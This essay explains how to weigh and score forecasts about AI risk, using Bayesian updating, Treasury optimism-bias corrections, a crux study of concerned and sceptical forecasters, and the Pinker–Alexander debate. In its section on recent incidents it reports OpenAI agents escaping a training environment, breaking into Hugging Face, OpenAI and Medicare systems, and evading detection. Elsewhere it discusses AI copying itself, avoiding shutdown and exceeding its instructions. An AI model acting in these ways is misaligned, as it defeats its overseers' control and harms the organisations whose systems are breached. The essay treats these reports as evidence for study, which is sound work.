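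A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI tutor improves children's exam results. An independent researcher would say the tutor works in 80% of cases where it does and in 20% of cases where it doesn't. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the tutor works, so it should raise the reader's estimate to 73%. This factor of four is called the likelihood ratio. The company that makes the tutor would praise it in 95% of cases where it works and in 90% of cases where it doesn't. Its praise has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 and should raise the estimate to 41%.

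So the company's motive means that its praise is almost no evidence that the tutor works, but the motive doesn't make the tutor any less likely to work. A reader who lowers her estimate because the company is boasting is making a mistake. She would have a better reason to lower it if the company kept quiet, because it is twice as likely to do so if the tutor doesn't work (10% against 5%). Her estimate should then fall to 25%.

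When someone has a motive to make an important claim, it is sensible to examine the evidence for it. In 2020, Pfizer stood to earn billions from its claim that its COVID-19 vaccine was about 95% effective. Regulators checked the trial, which had placebo and vaccine groups of about the same size. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. Pfizer's motive was a good reason to insist on seeing this data, which supported its claim.

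### How the Treasury corrects optimistic plans

The British government can correct optimistic plans without deciding whether the planners are deluded or dishonest, as long as it knows by how much similar estimates have been wrong. Some planners may deliberately give a low estimate to get a project approved, as Flyvbjerg has long argued.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to assessing spending proposals, tells officials to measure the average error in past forecasts and adjust new ones accordingly. Departments without their own data can use the percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a review of past projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The starting increase to estimated construction or purchase costs is 24% for ordinary buildings, 44% for ordinary civil engineering such as most new roads, 66% for unusual civil engineering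 such as an innovative railway, and 200% for equipment and software development. The guidance calls these figures upper bounds, but they are the average past errors for each type of project at an early stage of planning, so some projects exceeded them.

In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), planners expect an unusual engineering project to cost £100 million and add 66% to allow for optimism, for a total of £166 million. They then identify a problem that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. This raises the expected cost to £110 million but reduces the allowance from £66 million to £36 million, so the total falls to £146 million. Planners have to remove a specific risk, not just feel more confident, before they can reduce the allowance.

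There is some evidence that this works. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that once railway estimates included the standard allowances, costs rose by only 7% on average as projects moved through their stages.

The method fails without enough data, even for ordinary projects. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a percentage adjustment for benefits that fall short of forecasts. The Treasury's older guidance therefore told officials to work out how far the benefits could fall before a project stopped being worthwhile, and how likely that was. The Department for Transport has since collected more data, and its *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reports that forecasts of benefits are too optimistic as well.

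Nobody can calculate such a percentage for the claim that AI will bring long, rich and free lives. Suppose Henry gives this an 80% chance. If he or people like him had made a hundred similar forecasts at 80%, and 60 had come true, a reader could cut his figure to 60%. But transformative AI will arrive only once, and nobody has a record of forecasting its outcome. A reader can't use the Treasury's percentages instead, because they were measured on costs, and raising an 80% probability by 66% would give an impossible 133%.

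Even the direction of the correction is unclear. Henry's figure may be too high if he is too hopeful about his own plans, or too low if he reads mostly bad news about society. Someone who corrects only the optimists, or only the pessimists, has assumed in advance which group is wrong. Shorter-term forecasts about AI can be checked when their dates arrive, and forecasters can use their errors to correct later forecasts of the same kind. But a correction based on forecasts of exam scores or sales would still be a guess when applied to human extinction.

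### Checks for events that happen only once

The Treasury's advice about uncertain benefits also works for probabilities. The Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the point at which a decision would change. In one of its examples, officials expect a project to need an initial investment of £2 million, and calculate that it would be worthwhile at anything below about £2.58 million. They can then argue about whether a 29% overrun is likely, which is easier than agreeing on the exact cost.

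Irene might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and support a particular safety law as long as the chance is above 2%. She could be overestimating the chance nearly fivefold and still be right to support the law. If her threshold were 9%, even a slight overestimate could make her wrong to support it, so she should check her estimate much more carefully.

Another check is to ask whether one would accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* describes how people tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome news and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome news. Since almost any evidence permits belief but very little compels it, people accept welcome news more easily.

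People usually find a study more convincing when they agree with its result. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried to prevent this when they gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't help. It did help to have them ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

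An optimist can apply this to the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If she dismisses it as one badly designed product, she should ask whether she would also have dismissed a single product that worked. A pessimist who cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents should ask what he would have concluded if the agents had kept to their task.

The two results don't always deserve equal weight, though. One attack disproves the claim that AI agents never exceed their instructions, while one group of agents that followed its instructions can't prove it. But to show that such attacks are common, the pessimist needs to know how many other groups followed their instructions, just as the optimist needs to know how many hospital tools failed.

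## Finding the questions that divide the two sides

Two people can correct for bias and still give very different probabilities for the same event. They can then look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger question. Someone who fears AI because she expects it to develop aims of its own would worry less if she learned that it won't, so that question is a crux for her. Learning that AI won't replace truck drivers might not reduce her worry at all, in which case that question isn't a crux for her, even if she disagrees with the other person about it.

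### How much an answer is worth

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two measures to compare cruxes. Value of information is how much, on average, the answer to a question would change one person's belief. Value of discrimination is how much, on average, it would change the gap between two people's beliefs. A convergent crux narrows the gap and a divergent crux widens it.

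Both measures take into account how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, but would raise it to 90% if an AI seized control of a country's army by 2030. If she gives this a one-in-a-thousand chance, learning whether it happened would change her estimate by only about 0.18 percentage points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and don't count them as strong cruxes.

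In a worked example, a concerned forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also gives a 20% chance to another event, such as a breakthrough in making AI safe. If that event happens, her estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

Her estimate has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points, so the average change is about 7.5 points. But percentage points are a poor unit for small risks. A fall from 2% to 1% halves the risk, while a fall from 51% to 50% hardly matters. Information theory offers a better measure of the distance between an old probability *p* and a new one *q*:

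D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of information is the average distance:

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

For the concerned forecaster, this is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.042. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.811 to her, so the crux is worth 5.2% as much.

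Rosenberg and colleagues pair her with a sceptic who starts at 1%. He also has a crux with a 20% chance of happening, which would raise his estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. By the same formula, his crux is 9.5% as informative as an oracle, and both results match the report's range of 5% to 10%. If informativeness were measured in percentage points, the concerned forecaster's crux would be 20% as informative as an oracle, so anyone comparing cruxes from two studies should check that both used the same formula.

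### Why a good crux rarely closes a large gap

Julia puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and Karim puts it at 1%. Their crux is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. All their figures are invented.

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk if testers find it | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 60% | 30% | 17.5% |
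| Karim | 10% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

The gap will be 23.6 points if testers make the finding and 17.1 points if they don't. The average gap depends on whose probability for the finding is right. If Julia's 60% is right, her estimate will stay at 25% on average and Karim's will rise to 4%, so the gap will average 21 points. If Karim's 10% is right, his estimate will stay at 1% on average and Julia's will fall to 18.75%, so the gap will average 17.75 points.

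The gap narrows on average only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Suppose Karim also gave the finding a 60% chance, and would move to 1.6% if testers made it and 0.1% if they didn't. The gap would then be 28.4 or 17.4 points, and the average would be 0.6 × 28.4 + 0.4 × 17.4 = 24, the same as it is now, because each person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later. People who want to narrow a gap measured in percentage points should therefore look for near-term events that one of them expects and the other doesn't.

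This also makes it unlikely that any single question would close a large gap. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that if such a question existed, people "would already disagree less".

To find a crux, two people can take these steps:

1. Agree on the larger question, with a date and resolution criteria, and each give a probability.
2. Summarise each other's reasons until both accept the summaries.
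3. List events that could happen within a few years and would change either person's mind.
4. For each event, give its probability and the risk if it happens, then calculate the risk if it doesn't and check that it makes sense.
5. Rank the events by how far they would move each person and how far they would narrow the gap.

The check in step 4 catches many mistakes. If Karim gave the finding a 30% chance and said it would raise his estimate of the risk to 5%, that case alone would contribute 1.5 percentage points. That is more than his total of 1%, so he would have to change at least one of the three numbers.

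### What 22 forecasters found

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, the year after AI experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade one another in a forecasting tournament. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs made up of one person from each group held about 35 moderated video calls.

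Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, each to be forecast in about ten minutes, then chose four for about an hour's work each. The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

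| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The groups hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they didn't clearly move in either direction.

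Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The gap shows how far apart thoughtful people can be, but the sample is too small and selective to show how expert opinion divides in general. The researchers chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

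The best convergent crux, much like Julia and Karim's, was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each group, from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Ten independent questions this good, each closing 5% of the remaining gap, would still leave 60% of the original gap. Real cruxes also overlap, since an AI that can avoid shutdown probably has other worrying abilities, and the researchers didn't ask participants how strongly the cruxes were related.

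Most of the best cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned group's cruxes were mainly about whether researchers can make AI safe, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Further research on one group's questions might therefore do little to persuade the other. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, although public arguments about AI are often about them.

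One strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because people whose judgement you trust usually change their minds when they learn something new. But you can't tell from their change of mind what they learned, and if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, nobody will.

The groups also differed in what they accepted as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to species that met a more intelligent one. No single event before 2030 would settle which starting point is better. To get some evidence, the institute suggests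 studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than others.

### Where the two groups nearly agree

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The outcomes included human extinction, whether intended, accidental or caused by misuse; a halving of the population by AI with the wrong aims; and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of such AI, accidents or misuse.

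This finding links the forecasts to flourishing, because someone who expects humanity to survive may still expect people to live badly. A level below 4 would be very low. Japan, the lowest-scoring country in the Global Flourishing Study, averaged nearly 6, though on a different set of questions.

The agreement is weaker than the totals suggest. The researchers included more outcomes and allowed more time, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed. A question with a 2100 deadline helps separate the two effects. It concerned the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before then. The median answers were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The concerned estimate was 32 times as high, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger. The groups' forecasts therefore remain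 far apart when disasters that leave many survivors are counted but the deadline stays at 2100.

The two groups also differ on timing, with the concerned group expecting most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spreading it more evenly over the thousand years. If the sceptics are right, there may be time to observe the danger and respond, and most of the victims would be people who haven't been born yet. Someone who counts only people alive today would therefore care much less about the sceptics' 30% than about the concerned group's 40%.

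Nearly everyone expected AI to surpass humans at most work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that many tasks would still require people.

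A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the question about the main force hard to interpret. The question might cover people who choose to follow AI advisers that serve their interests, or people who gradually merge with machines. Whether these count as losses depends on the theory of flourishing. The well-being question has the opposite problem, because people who lost all influence but reported contented lives could still score above 4, and the list would then not count their relative disempowerment as a harm. An objective list theorist who values control might therefore give a total above 40% without disagreeing about what will happen.

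The participants' policy views may also be closer than their probability estimates. One sceptic regarded a 1% risk as high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same way they would to a 25% chance.

### What recent incidents mean for the best crux

In 2023, forecasters had to imagine AI systems that could escape human control, but by 2026 AI agents had done some of the things those forecasters imagined. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI's agents worked out how to communicate and escaped from a training environment in July. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own, and OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Another OpenAI agent broke into an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

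These incidents make it more likely, but not certain, that testers will report dangerous capabilities by 2030. An agent that can escape and go unnoticed has some of the skills it would need to avoid shutdown, but it would also have to copy itself to outside computers, find a way to pay for them and keep running while people tried to stop it. Today's models can also complete longer and harder software tasks, but this is only indirect evidence that a model could do all this.

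Suppose the incidents lead Karim to raise the chance of such a finding from 10% to 30%, and Julia to raise it from 60% to 80%. If nothing else in their table changes, Karim's estimate of catastrophe rises from 1% to 2.2% and Julia's from 25% to 27.5%. Karim has more than doubled his estimate, yet the gap has grown from 24 percentage points to 25.3. Evidence can therefore support the pessimist and persuade the sceptic without narrowing the gap between their estimates.

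Some sceptics don't accept the incidents as evidence of an existential threat. Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the Medicare breach shows a mundane danger, which AI companies make worse by fixating on a future "machine god". Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, concedes in an interview with Mounk (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*) that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, but he compares the risk of AI wiping out humanity to the risk of aliens landing tomorrow.

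Neither man took part in the 2023 study, so neither had agreed in it to change his mind. But their responses show that a crux can fail when a sceptic asks for a real demonstration without describing it beforehand, because the sceptic can then dismiss almost any incident as a failure of ordinary security. The study's concerned participants accepted that they would worry less if testers had found no such capabilities by 2030.

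### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks people exaggerate the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks the risk is large. In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) refused because he thinks such debates reward clever insults, and asked whether bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. The exchange continued until late November, and much of it can be turned into verifiable predictions.

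In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and complains that Alexander gives no dates. Pinker then points out that *AI 2027* called 2027 the most likely year when it was published, and that 2027 was about six weeks away as he wrote. But in the ending he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. A peaceful 2027 would count against the scenario's timetable, but it wouldn't refute an undated forecast of extinction.

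Pinker dismisses Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange. Such numbers do rest on judgement, but so does calling a risk exaggerated, and readers can compare the two judgements only if they know roughly how large Pinker thinks the risk is.

Pinker and Alexander argue at length about the word "intelligence". Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He mentions a joke paper arguing that machines can't be larger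 than people because size has many dimensions. A snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a cruise ship is bigger than both.

Part of this dispute is only about words. Both men could accept that newer models do better than older ones on nearly every test and still disagree about whether to call this "more intelligence". If they replaced "intelligence" with a list of tasks, they could forecast when AI will do each one better than human experts.

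Pinker's point about experiments, however, is a real prediction. If he is right, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. That would slow an AI designing a weapon, but it would also slow the cures that Amodei predicts, so anyone who uses this argument against the pessimists should apply it to the optimists too.

Alexander's evidence can also be interpreted another way. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. This could mean that AI has one general ability, or that companies improve many separate abilities at once by spending more on all of them. Alexander replies that models often improve at skills nobody specifically trained them in. Whether they do is a better test because it distinguishes between the two explanations.

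Alexander also criticises Pinker's record, saying that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report, reports that Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become. Alexander concludes that AI progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just below human level. This is a good argument against confidence in such a ceiling, but it doesn't show how far above human level AI will go or what goals a more capable AI would have.

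The more important disagreement may be about what an AI would want. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them. Pinker thinks such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Alexander, in Robbins's account, believes that a machine can develop goals its builders never intended. Pinker also thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity protects us, while Alexander expects people to hand over control.

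The table lists possible observations that would count against each side. Each observation would need a date and resolution criteria before anyone could bet on it.

| Disagreement | Would count against Pinker | Would count against Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | New models keep improving at skills nobody trained them in | New models improve only at skills their developers target |
| Experiments | AI cuts the time from a drug's discovery to its approval by most of its present length | AI suggests many more drugs, but testing them takes as long as before |
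| Unintended goals | Newer agents exceed their instructions as often as older ones, despite training against it | Such behaviour becomes much rarer as agents become more capable |
| Human control | Companies let AI run power grids and chip factories without a way for people to intervene | People keep the power to intervene, even where AI does better alone |

Higher AI test scores would no longer help much in deciding between the two views, because hardly anyone now expects progress to stop at once. Whether AI agents pursue unintended goals is a better test. Suppose agents have an 80% chance of continuing to exceed their instructions if Alexander is right, and a 30% chance if Pinker is right. A reader who starts out giving Alexander's view a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 40% if the behaviour continues and lower it to about 7% if it becomes rare. These figures are invented,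 but Pinker and Alexander could supply their own.

Their disagreement also resembles the one between the two groups of forecasters. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who worry about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning from dubious assumptions. The complaint doesn't apply to Alexander's argument about progress, which is short and relies on a trend. It is stronger against the argument that a more capable AI would kill everyone, which has more steps.

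Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy. Robbins observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and legal liability. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They could therefore support many of the same safety rules while disagreeing about whether to slow development.

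### Whether the two sides have different values

If Pinker and Alexander disagree mainly about how AI will behave, evidence could in principle bring them closer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study from the business school INSEAD, suggests that disagreements about AI are typically of this kind. It used several language models to analyse arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, where leading supporters and critics of AI have appeared, and to sort the premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values.

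On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about causes. Optimists tended to believe that engineers can design how a complex system behaves, while pessimists expected behaviour to emerge that nobody designed. On jobs, one side thought that economic theories based on earlier technologies still apply, and the other thought that AI makes them obsolete. *Why They Disagree* found no significant disagreement about moral values on either subject. It traces both disputes to different views of how well people can understand and foresee what they are doing.

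This fits the 2023 study, in which the two groups also differed mainly over what will happen. That study had only 22 forecasters, though they gave numbers and questioned each other for weeks. The podcast analysis covers what people say in public, and speakers may leave out moral premises they expect listeners to share. It also describes the arguments without judging whether they are sound.

Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible and that people need an income, so people debating extinction or unemployment may never discuss the values they disagree about. Those disagreements would come up much sooner in a debate about relative disempowerment.

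Pinker and Alexander disagree about at least one moral question. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", while Alexander points to signs of something like pain inside AI models and compares doubters to surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. They partly disagree about a fact, which is whether machines can feel anything. But if machines can, two people could agree on every forecast in this exchange and still disagree about whether the future was going well, because one counts machine suffering and the other counts only human lives.

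## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast about life after transformative AI, but many smaller forecasts about AI have come due since 2022. An outcome helps decide between two views only if the people who held them predicted different things, so a reader needs to know what each side predicted as well as who was right.

### How to score a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will. To check this, take all her forecasts at one probability and calculate:

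Share that came true = events that happened / forecasts made

Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance to each of 50 events and 31 of them happened. That is 62%, so she was overconfident. A small sample is weak evidence of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes five forecasts at 80% will see two or more of them fail about a quarter of the time.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had little experience in AI and expected it to surpass human workers by 2030 or soon after. Some of them gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the right answer. Across seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did, because revenue reached $30.4 billion and the median forecast was $16 billion. The 77% is only a rough guide,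 because everyone answered the same seven questions and a single surprise could make dozens of people miss together. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a far larger study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The study found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

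A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 21 of 70 days. Laura forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, which is perfectly calibrated. Martin says 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them. He says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on five. Martin is as well calibrated as Laura, but people can plan around his forecasts.

The Brier score shows the difference. For *N* forecasts, where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

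Brier score = sum of (*p* − *o*)² / *N*

Laura scores 0.7² = 0.49 on each rainy day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry one, so her average is (21 × 0.49 + 49 × 0.09)/70 = 0.21. Martin's is 0.11, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Forecasters can also expect their best scores when they report the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 90%.

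Brier scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.13 points better than always guessing 50%, while prediction markets on sport scored only 0.04 points better than guessing that way. Sport is harder to predict, so the gap doesn't show that the professionals are more skilled than the markets.

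A single forecast is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outsider's review, includes Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so he scored 0.36, but even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on about four in ten forecasts made at 60%. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. He gave no number, so the reviewer couldn't score the prediction and could only call it mostly false.

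The likelihood ratio compares two views instead of scoring one person:

Likelihood ratio = P(outcome, if view A is right) / P(outcome, if view B is right)

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If view A gave an outcome a 60% chance, view B gave it 20%, and it happened, the ratio of those probabilities is 3. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour A by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

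### What the 2022 tournament found

The most careful scoring so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global threats. The AI experts and superforecasters failed to agree on the risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

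Superforecasters and experts both expected too little of AI and too much of climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

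Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Among older technology forecasts, those that simply extended trends also did well.

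Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but there is no sign that it beat extending the past trend. A reader who wants to predict next year's value of something that is already measured can therefore start by extending the trend, and can ask anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why.

### How far the AI results favour the experts

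Four AI results surprised both groups. Three are scores on tests for language models, and the fourth is AI's gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows how likely each group had thought each result was.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
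| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts did better each time, though neither group did well. On the Olympiad, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. These scores are close because the Brier score differs little between one very low probability and another. The likelihood ratio shows the gap more clearly, since the experts thought the gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

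The four results were not independent. The same companies were improving the same kind of model, so someone who underestimated its progress in mathematics was likely to underestimate it elsewhere. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence. It would make a reader who had trusted the two groups equally over 98% confident that the experts' view of AI progress was better.

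In an invented example, everyone agrees that each of four results has an 80% chance if AI progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. The experts give fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters give it 8%. For any one result, the experts' probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 23.75%, the superforecasters' is 11%, and the ratio is about 2.2. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives 22. But all four results together are almost impossible without fast progress, so the correct ratio is only about 25/8, or 3.1. The first result alone gives 2.2, so the other three add little.

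The experts' lead on AI may also reflect a tendency among people who work on a technology to expect more of it. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The tournament's AI experts may not have known AI especially well. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants.

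### Why accuracy so far says little about extinction

The institute also checked whether the people who forecast best in the short run were more or less worried about long-run dangers. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, including extinction, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The test could have missed a weak link, because it used only 38 questions and most participants scored within a narrow range.

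It helps to separate the claim about speed from the claim about danger. Amodei and Yudkowsky both expect AI to improve fast, but Amodei expects it to bring cures and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Suppose fast progress by 2026 had a 70% chance under the hopeful view, 75% under the fearful view, and 25% under a view that progress would be slow. A reader who began with a third on each and has since seen fast progress should now give them about 41%, 44% and 15%. The slow view's probability has fallen by more than half, while the ratio between the other two has barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's view loses less than the slow view in this example, because their main claim is that AI will affect society slowly, whatever its test scores.

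The tournament's follow-up survey gives some direct evidence that different views on how fast AI will advance explain only part of the disagreement about risk. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply, arrives by 2070. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was nearly nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it.

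In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to do every human task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The two groups' forecasts for five AI tests were almost equally accurate. The small difference favoured those with later dates and could easily be due to chance.

The survey's respondents predicted AI's effects less accurately than its abilities. Their forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five tests, but they predicted only half of the actual revenue. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The revenue figure is some evidence against a slow spread of AI through the economy, though it measures what customers pay rather than how much they benefit.

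Waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would produce a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters.

More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of 9, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09. Even a result in the experts' favor would mainly be evidence about how fast AI is progressing.

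### Who graded "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on the predictions he made in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander was Kokotajlo's co-author by then, but opponents have also praised the predictions.

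AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and its authors graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

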